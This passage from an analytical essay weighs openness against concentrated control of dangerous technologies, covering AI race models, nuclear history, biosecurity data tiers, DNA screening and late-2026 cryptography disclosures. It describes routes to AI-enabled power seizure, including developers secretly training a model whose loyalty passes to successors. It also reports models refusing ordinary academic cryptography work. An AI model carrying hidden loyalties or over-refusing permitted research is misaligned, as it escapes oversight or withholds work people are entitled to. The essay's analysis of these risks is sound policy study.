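- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

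For example, two bitter rivals (e = 1) know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 for Team A and 1.3 for Team B. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 1.0, and B can win by choosing a level just under 0.3. That gives B almost a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1, whereas B gets nothing if A wins. A therefore has to lower its safety too. It can stop at 0.2, because B could then only tie, even with no precautions, but this leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If A had led by a full point or more, it could have won with complete safety.

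In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to 1. Close rivals are dangerous because a small lead leaves little room for precautions.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. With two bitter rivals and a μ of 2, there is no disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point becomes half a point more likely to win, but it also makes its AI one point more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

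If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability, because weaker teams gain more from taking risks. The winner's capability is 4/3 on average, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3. If everyone's capability is public, the chance of disaster rises to 5/12, because close rivals can see how close they are. The table also applies the model's formulas to two other cases, keeping μ at 2.

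| Teams | Chance of disaster if they know nothing | If they know only their own capability | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these examples, danger increases with the number of teams and decreases as the teams become friendlier. A single team would have no one to race against and so no reason to cut safety. This is a real argument for concentration, but the model counts only the teams' own gains and leaves out the public, so it cannot show what a lone winner might do to everyone else.

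The result about information depends on assuming that even the tiniest lead wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets luck affect who wins. A team then gains less by cutting corners on safety, and teams that discover they are far apart compete less. When luck matters enough, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, although close rivals still cut corners. The warning about parity therefore seems more robust than the warning about openness.

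Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that the race is more dangerous if the losers' systems can do harm too, because weaker teams take more risks and each team relies on the others to be careful. Neither version includes an inspector or a binding agreement, though real governments could at least attempt both.

### What nuclear weapons suggest

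Niels Bohr, whose faith in openness gave Kantrowitz the title of his essay, wanted to prevent a nuclear arms race by sharing information. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, but Churchill distrusted him. In June 1950 Bohr published an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", in which countries would have free access to information about each other. In the race model, openness would show rivals how close they were, but Bohr hoped it would also reduce their enmity. The Korean War began later that month, and no government took up his proposal, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

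The United States had already proposed central control instead. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, and no country could veto punishment for cheating. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan was never adopted. Moving from rivalry to a single authority is difficult because whoever gives up power first has to trust everyone else.

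The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 ended America's monopoly. According to Bostrom, the test would have come within another year or two even without spies. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the rivalry became more stable in the mid-1960s, when each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Parity may therefore be dangerous while rivals are racing to build a weapon but safer once neither can gain by using it. How much luck this outcome required is still in dispute.

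In 1953 President Eisenhower tried a middle course. His Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries nuclear technology and training for civilian use, and led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. India promised to use a Canadian reactor and American heavy water for peaceful purposes, but used them to make the plutonium for the nuclear weapon it tested in 1974.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, deliberately concentrated power. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only nine have it today. The treaty probably helped, though so did the cost of building a bomb and American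 promises to defend allies.

Secrecy did not stop A. Q. Khan from spreading uranium-enrichment technology. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to a European enrichment company. In the mid-1970s he took secret centrifuge designs home and helped Pakistan to enrich uranium, buying many of the parts from Western companies. His network later sold equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and collapsed after authorities intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. Khan relied on an insider's knowledge and suppliers who asked few questions, not on open publication. But Libya never got a working enrichment plant from its purchases, so technical skill and industrial capacity still mattered.

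This history gives more support for controlling scarce materials and inspecting the places that handle them than for putting everything under one authority. Nobody managed to create such an authority, and concentrated control within states brought its own dangers. Cremer and Kemp point out that an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval. They also argue that nuclear secrecy weakened democratic control of the armed forces and may have done little to slow the spread of the bomb.

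### How a small group could seize a state

Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak plans and workers can strike. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems could do such work, a small group would no longer have to persuade thousands of people to help. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by an organisation that gives career advice, describes several ways this could lead to a seizure of power:

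- A government could build military AI systems that obey one official rather than the law.
- Developers could secretly train a system to serve them. If it then helped to train its successors, it could pass on the same loyalty.
- A company or country with a large lead in hacking could take over or disable another state's military systems.
- A company could become so rich that the government depended on it for most of its revenue, or could bias the AI advisers that voters and politicians rely on.

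These routes could reinforce one another, since a group that controls a government can more easily become rich and influence what people believe. The resulting regime might be unusually hard to remove. Strikes would not threaten it if the economy did not need workers. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's aims after the dictator died. If the regime ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies.

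All this is speculative, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, competition may keep AI companies close in capability, and a would-be dictator might fear that the AI would turn against them. But the open-weight models that worry people who study misuse also make it harder for one company to get far ahead, so restricting them could increase the danger of someone using AI to seize power.

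A single controller also lacks outside correction. Large studies of teams found that hierarchy harms their performance only slightly on average, but most teams have rivals and customers who expose their errors. In 1954 American scientists secretly prepared the Castle Bravo nuclear test and predicted an explosion of 6 megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Radioactive fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside physicists might have missed the error too, but they had no chance to find it because the work was secret. A world authority could make the same kind of mistake with a more dangerous technology.

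There is a serious case that concentrating power would be safer. 80,000 Hours grants that a sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, that a world with one dominant country would have no wars between great powers, and that fewer people would be able to misuse biological weapons. But it objects that the struggle to become the sole power could be very dangerous, because competitors who expect to lose everything will take greater risks.

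### A few powers or many?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from that danger. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They reject a secret American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. They argue that satellites could easily spot the project's data centre, and that China would not wait to see whether the project gave America complete dominance or ran out of control.

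*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts something like nuclear deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on advanced AI would expect rivals to sabotage its project, first by spying and quietly corrupting the training, then with open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, missiles. To keep such a conflict limited, states would agree in advance on what counts as a threat, allow inspections and build large data centres far from cities.

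The great powers would thus restrain each other but cooperate against terrorists and small hostile states. They would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and forbid the open-weight release of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues think public release could be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are more likely than a superpower to build a biological weapon.

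This strategy divides power among a few states and excludes everyone else. It also relies on rivals knowing each other's progress, and in the model that knowledge made the race more dangerous. But teams in the model can respond to a rival only by cutting safety, while states could also disable the rival's project. That might stop a reckless race, but a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a threat could start a war. Smaller countries would have to trust the great powers to share the benefits. Trying to keep weapons from terrorists seems easier to defend than threatening sabotage, though it depends on chips staying scarce and traceable.

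*Welcome New Players*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, also warns that if people believe a single AI is about to take over the world, their governments have a reason to attack first, even if the belief is false. But the institute wants to prevent a takeover by keeping many independent players rather than a few armed ones. It sees civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, because specialists with different goals together solve problems that none could solve alone. It wants future AI systems to join this cooperation on terms that each side can refuse.

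Foresight Institute's model is the American constitution, which gives institutions limited powers and sets them against each other. The aim was to avoid tyranny rather than to find a perfect ruler, so slow decisions are worth accepting. Foresight Institute's view is close to Callaghan's, but it explains better than he does why many different players are safer than one wise one. It also suggests encrypted tests that would let outsiders check an AI model without seeing how it works, so companies could prove that they met shared safety standards without revealing their secrets.

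Such checks work best on people and companies that need others to cooperate. They would do little to stop someone who wanted to die and could make a deadly virus alone, the case that worries Bostrom most. Supporters of defensive acceleration would reply that better protection could keep such a person from succeeding, but protection against pathogens does not yet exist on the necessary scale.

### Misuse against tyranny

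The choice therefore depends on two risks. Distributing power probably makes catastrophic misuse more likely, but lasting tyranny less likely, than concentrating it would. The table gives made-up probabilities of each over a century, with misuse first. Assuming both are equally bad, the arrangement with the lower total is safer.

| Assumption | Distributed power | Concentrated power | Safer arrangement |
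|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons stay hard to make | 2% + 2% = 4% | 1% + 10% = 11% | Distributed |
| They become easy to make | 20% + 2% = 22% | 5% + 10% = 15% | Concentrated |
| They become easy to make, and AI makes tyranny more likely | 20% + 2% = 22% | 5% + 25% = 30% | Distributed |

When weapons are easy to make, concentrating power lowers the chance of misuse by 15 percentage points. It is therefore safer as long as it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 15 points, which means to a total below 17 per cent. Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to know whether the chance of tyranny would be above or below that figure.

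The answer also depends on how bad tyranny would be. Let r be the badness of a lasting tyranny divided by that of a catastrophe from misuse. Concentration is safer if

(misuse it prevents) > r × (tyranny it adds).

In the table's middle case, concentrating power lowers the risk of misuse by 15 points and raises the risk of tyranny by 8, so it is safer only if r is below about 1.9. Someone who expects the survivors of a pandemic to rebuild within a few generations, but an AI-run dictatorship to last indefinitely, might set r much higher. Someone who thinks a secure ruler would let most people live comfortably might set r below 1.

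The world could also concentrate power over only a few dangerous things. Suppose, again in the middle case, that strict controls on the scarcest materials and equipment cut the chance of misuse from 20 per cent to 10 and raised the chance of tyranny only from 2 per cent to 3. The total would be 13 per cent, lower than if power were fully concentrated or fully distributed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved something like this for uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and count.

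## Can collaboration stay open while dangerous knowledge is held back?

Knowledge is harder to control than uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because people who pass knowledge on still have it. One response is to put more money and talent into protective inventions, so that a defence exists before the danger does. Another is to let many people take part in research but restrict who can see the most dangerous details.

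### Building the defence first

In 2002 Bostrom named the first approach "differential technological development". He assumed that people will eventually invent most of what they can invent, but argued that they can still influence the order. He said they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against other technologies. Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and co-authors added in 2022 that a new technology can protect against an existing one by making it safer, limiting the harm it does, or replacing it, as wind turbines replace coal-fired power stations.

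Even a small change in timing can matter. Suppose a tool for designing viruses will arrive in 24 months and a reliable way to detect such viruses in 27, leaving people exposed for three months. If extra funding brings the detector forward by four months, it will be ready a month before the tool.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to AI by calling for faster development of AI tools for tasks such as forecasting, verifying treaties and spotting new pathogens. Forethought expects that with such a push, tools that companies already want to sell would arrive only weeks or months sooner, but neglected ones perhaps years sooner. One group can often build a protective tool alone, whereas delaying a dangerous one may require wide agreement. Forethought also warns that tools for cooperation could help a clique gain and keep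 power.

### Buterin's d/acc

In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned this idea into a political programme called d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), a sequel to the original essay, argues that distributed power does best where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules the rest. His models include Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of South-East Asia that lowland states found hard to control. If he is right, the dispersed power that Callaghan wants will last only where defence is easy, so people who want to spread power should care which technologies arrive first.

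Buterin defends each part of the name by describing what happens without it. Spreading technology without favouring defence may hold off a dictator for a while, but it leaves everyone open to attack. Favouring defence under central control requires trusting the centre, which may itself be the source of the danger. Trying to slow technology down means giving up its benefits and losing ground to whoever secretly carries on. He grants that restraint has worked so far for nuclear weapons, but does not expect such strategies to work for ever.

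The programme covers four main fields:

- physical defence, which includes solar power and batteries that keep working when a central grid fails;
- biological defence, for instance air filters, tests of waste water for new germs, and vaccines that anyone may produce;
- computer security, including mathematical proofs that a program does what it should;
- defence against false information, such as Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users add corrections to posts.

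Some biological defences work without anyone knowing which germ is coming. Suppose each person with a new airborne virus would infect three others. If filtered air halves that number, and masks and staying at home cut the rest by 40 per cent, each case leads to 0.9 new ones (3 × 0.5 × 0.6) and the outbreak dies out. The filters work without anyone having to publish or hide anything about the virus, so they are unusually easy to reconcile with open research.

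#### Liability and a pause on hardware

Buterin found the criticism from AI safety researchers most compelling. They argued that AI far better than humans might be only about six years away, which would leave too little time to build all these defences. In their view, speeding up beneficial technology would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down harmful technology. In the 2025 essay, Buterin proposes two measures in response.

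Buterin's first choice is liability, which lets victims sue those who cause harm with AI. He would place it mainly on users, since they decide what the AI does. Some users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for the companies that develop AI or provide it as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do great harm, which would give power companies and laboratories a reason to improve their security. But courts act after the damage, and Buterin admits that liability does little about armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

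Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if he became convinced that liability was too weak. New industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that stops the hardware from running unless it receives a signature every week from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would work for all the machines or for none, so a government could not exempt its own army.

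This compromise is clever because no single body could keep the machines running on its own. But any one of the three could stop them all, which is a lot of power to give an organisation that a large state might threaten or bribe. The scheme would also affect only machines built with the chip. Buterin calls both measures temporary, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

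#### Does defence have to succeed everywhere?

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defensive acceleration can work as a complete strategy. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. If dangerous abilities spread to everybody, they will reach some people whom the threat of retaliation does not deter, such as suicide terrorists. Stopping these people would require a working defence against every weapon of mass destruction they might build. Barnett and Scher call this "a very strong requirement" and expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to stay much easier to make than to block.

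Barnett and Scher's objection to defensive acceleration (d/acc) seems to be a strong argument against relying on it alone, but a weak one against funding it. If there are four dangerous fields and defence has an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding in each, the chance that it succeeds in all of them is about 66 per cent. With ten fields, it is about 35 per cent. But raising the chance of success in one field from 50 to 90 per cent would still prevent many disasters, and Barnett and Scher accept that d/acc may avoid some risks.

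Buterin himself raised a different worry in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI developer grows at the same exponential rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth speeds up as a developer gets more capable, the leader pulls away. Suppose one company starts 25 per cent ahead and doubles its abilities every year, while its rival improves by 80 per cent a year. After five years, the leader is more than twice as capable as its rival. In that case, good air filters and secure computers would not be enough to keep power distributed.

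### Staged release and vetted access

Protective inventions take time to develop, so people also try to hold back specific knowledge until those inventions are ready. In a staged release, the developer decides when each version comes out and withholds the strongest for a while. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared would help people write disinformation. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had published their own copy.

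Staged release fails in this way whenever someone else can build the same thing. It is also hard to learn from, because nobody can tell whether the delay prevented misuse or there would have been little misuse anyway.

Companies now stage the release of individual abilities as well as whole models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. This is also vetted access, in which the owner of a tool or finding decides who can be trusted to use it, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

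Vetting turns away some honest applicants and admits some dangerous ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom intend harm, and the reviewers turn away 90 per cent of those ten and 5 per cent of everyone else. On average, they refuse about 500 honest applicants and admit one dangerous one. The chance that at least one dangerous applicant gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. That risk might be acceptable for a tool that finds ordinary software flaws, because others can repair the damage, but it would be reckless for a method of starting a pandemic. Vetting also cannot catch someone who is honest when they apply and changes later, and it tends to favour people at famous institutions because reviewers can check them easily.

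### Tiers for hazardous biological data

Biologists already restrict some data to protect patients' privacy. In February 2026 Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and co-authors proposed in *Science* that governments also restrict some biological data for safety. They describe five "biosecurity data levels", named after the safety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Most biological data would stay open. The higher levels would cover the small share that connects changes in a virus to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads, and users would have to meet stricter requirements to access it.

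The proposal focuses on data because AI models in biology learn from it, and leaving dangerous data out of one model may achieve little if anyone can add it back. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA released in 2025, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. James Black and colleagues then trained the model further on 110 viruses that infect humans, and recovered some of the ability that the developers had tried to prevent. They could do this because the sequences were public. Tiers would therefore work best for unpublished results, and can do little about data already on thousands of computers.

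In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used tiered access to publish their research on AI-designed proteins that could evade the screening of DNA orders. The paper appeared in *Science*, but they left the riskier data and software with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit. Researchers who want these materials have to say who they are and how they will use them, and experts review each request.

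Everyone can read what was wrong and that a fix exists, but the details go only to people with a reason to have them. This arrangement depends on a small organisation judging strangers by their written applications. If its reviewers are too strict, scientists in countries the reviewers know little about will lose out. Indonesia stopped sharing flu samples over a similar grievance.

### Checking a DNA order without reading it

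Someone who has a dangerous sequence still needs the physical DNA, and a company that screens its orders against a list of hazards can refuse to make it. Barnett and Scher mention monitoring DNA synthesis as a way to reduce some biological risks at small cost.

Screening creates two secrecy problems. Customers do not want outsiders to see their orders, which may contain a valuable invention. The people who keep the list of dangerous sequences do not want to publish it, because attackers would learn which ones experts fear most.

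SecureDNA, a free screening system, uses cryptography to avoid both problems. In a simplified example with small numbers, 2 stands for a piece of an order.

1. The DNA company picks a secret number, 3, and raises 2 to that power. It sends the result, 8, to the screening service.
2. The service cannot tell what the order was, since 8 could be 2³ or simply 8. It raises 8 to the power of its own secret key, 5, and returns 32,768.
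3. The company undoes its own step by taking the cube root, which gives 32, or 2⁵.
4. The company compares 32 with a list of hazards that the service has already raised to the fifth power. If 2 is a hazard, 32 is on the list.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out that the key is 5. The real system uses arithmetic that makes this practically impossible, and splits the key between several computers so that stealing one part does not reveal the list. It also breaks each order into short overlapping pieces, so it can recognise a fragment of a hazard.

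Experts decide which DNA sequences to list as dangerous, and outsiders cannot easily check their choices. Screening will miss a hazard that nobody has listed, and it does nothing about companies that do not screen. Even companies that do may be easy to fool. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested this with the FBI's approval by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so voluntary screening by most of the industry protects people much less than it might seem to.

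### Two ways to announce a weakness

In late 2026, two cryptography announcements made a few days apart offered an unusual chance to compare openness with secrecy. Anthropic took part in both.

#### The lattice results of 30 November

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds, and lattice cryptography relies on this difficulty. Two lattice methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Both use grids with extra structure, which makes them efficient but might also help an attacker.

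On 16 November Anthropic privately sent results, including a new quantum attack on some structured lattices, to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group's 21 members serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported the group's launch on 29 November, when people online were speculating that AI had broken encryption. Anthropic published the results the next day, and the group immediately published its view of them.

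CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not come close to breaking the standards. Breaking even their weakest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. Older attacks need much less computation but are still nowhere near practical.

The result matters because the new attack takes fewer steps than the old one once the grid is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the old attack on a grid of size n takes 2^n steps and the new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²). When n is 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one 2^1280, so the new one is useless. When n is 4,096, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one 2^2880, although neither is practical. The two standards keep n at 256 and gain strength in another way, but CIRG expects people to improve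 the attack soon.

CIRG therefore advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods, choose the highest security level they can, combine methods that rest on different mathematics, and design systems so that they can replace a broken method quickly. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. Outsiders rarely hear about failed attacks, though a long list of them is one of the best reasons to trust a system.

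Others could contribute immediately. On 1 December the security company Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), which advises people who already use these standards. Checking results is not always quick. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, discussed two attacks that Anthropic had published in July. Anyone could check the attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The other, a faster attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, was harder to check. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

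#### The withheld weaknesses of 5 December

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027.

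Whether this secrecy helps depends on timing. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for replacing vulnerable systems. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the cryptography, and z the number of years until attackers can break it. Some information is in danger if

x + y > z.

A bank's login data needs to stay secret only briefly, because yesterday's login is worthless. If the bank needs three years to switch and publication would let attackers in after one, its customers are exposed for two years. They avoid that exposure if secrecy keeps attackers out for four years. Medical records that must stay private for twenty years are at risk either way, because attackers may store the encrypted files until they can read them. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting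 encrypted information for this purpose.

Secrecy also loses value if others find the same weaknesses. Two companies found them separately within months, so a third may well do so soon, and it may not tell anybody. The announcement could help it by confirming that the weaknesses exist. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had attended a private briefing. Prince told people to assume that the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography. This advice was useful to defenders, but attackers could also learn from it where to look.

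#### What each choice gave people

| | Published lattice results | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | A method they can study, and specific advice | A strong reason to switch sooner, with details for only a few |
| Attackers | A method too costly to use, which they can try to improve | News that weaknesses exist, and hints about where |
| Excluded outsiders | The same papers as everyone else | No way to check the danger or which systems are affected |

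Outsiders were in an uncomfortable position on 5 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves and that the joint statement did not say whether these were affected. The NSA had described "a significant threat", but said in a statement issued with two other government bodies on the same day that it saw no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

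Anthropic published an attack that nobody can carry out and withheld findings that might be much more dangerous. The calmer reaction to the published attack therefore probably had more to do with its content than with how the company announced it, and it would be unfair to conclude that openness worked better. Anthropic's attacks in July did not affect any system in use either. The company appears to publish freely when no working system is at risk, which is close to what coordinated disclosure has always recommended.

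However, coordinated disclosure normally ends on a fixed date. The joint statement set no date and named no independent reviewers. If an attack is practical to run, a company can prove that it works, without revealing how, by breaking a test key that outsiders chose. If it is impractical, the companies could let a group like CIRG read it in confidence, as Anthropic did with the lattice results.

### Does secrecy bring back the power asymmetry?

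By Callaghan's standards it does, because a few people now have information that everyone else needs and cannot get. How serious this is depends on whether they keep only the finding secret or also stop others from looking for it.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use but opposes slowing discovery itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same things, because mathematics is not confined to one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument does not depend on that. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly argues that limits on research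 could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

The American government may already have gone beyond keeping findings secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government has acted sensibly. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputed claims that it had asked companies to pause. People outside these conversations cannot tell who is right, which is a drawback of holding them in secret.

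Restrictions on the models affect many more people. Anthropic and OpenAI promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, protests in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that models have begun to refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that such limits could stifle independent research on cryptography, as the NSA has sought to do at various times for half a century.

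That fear seems reasonable if the restrictions last. A company that keeps one attack secret for six months has a temporary advantage. But if only a few companies and one spy agency can use the best tools to look for attacks, they will have the next discoveries too. They would also lose the outside critics most likely to notice their mistakes. The agency has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications and reads other people's.

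Still, giving every researcher an unrestricted model would also give it to criminals. Vetted access for academic cryptographers would be a better compromise, as long as the people who grant it are not the ones whose secrets the research might expose.

### Several centres of decision

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share control without a single ruler or a free-for-all. In 1961 her husband Vincent, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, had used the word "polycentric" for cities in which many independent bodies make decisions but take account of each other. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred people from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. Villagers could easily check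 this, and anyone who broke the rule paid a fine.

Ostrom found eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who monitor behaviour are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
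6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Higher authorities respect the users' right to organise themselves.
8. In large systems, smaller organisations fit inside larger ones.

Several of these conditions are good tests of selective secrecy. GISAID, which runs a virus database, sets its own rules and judges its own disputes, so it does poorly on the third and sixth. An arrangement in which two companies and a government decide what the world may know about the cryptography it uses also does poorly on both.

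But two differences weaken the comparison between dangerous knowledge and a pasture. A published method can spread anywhere, with no equivalent of a pasture's fence to contain it. A small penalty for a first offence also makes sense when someone grazes one extra cow, because that does little harm, but not when the offence could start a pandemic.

Ienca and Vayena (2018), in *Dual use in the 21st century*, propose a decentralised system for governing research that people could misuse. Such research now happens in many fields, including gene editing and medical implants, and some people do it in garages, outside any university. Ienca and Vayena doubt that one authority could keep up. They want research institutions, states, international bodies and private groups to make rules at their own levels and coordinate with each other. Amateur biologists, for example, have written their own codes of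 practice. In 2017, by contrast, a German agency warned that anyone doing genetic engineering outside a licensed facility faced a fine of up to €50,000 or three years in prison. Enforcement is probably the weakest point of a decentralised system, and Ienca and Vayena leave open how it would work.

Whether several centres make people safer depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose five independent bodies review a dangerous project and each has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the danger. If the project needs only one approval, as the horsepox paper did, it goes ahead 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6^5). If it needs all five, it goes ahead 1 per cent of the time (0.4^5). But if each body also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of harmless projects, only 59 per cent of harmless projects pass all five reviews (0.9^5). It makes sense to require several approvals for the few kinds of work that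 could cause an irreversible disaster, and only one for everything else.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently, which is hard when they all get their information from the same source. If a university panel, a standards agency and a foreign government all have to assess a secret weakness in cryptography from a summary by the company that found it, their agreement is worth little more than a single opinion.
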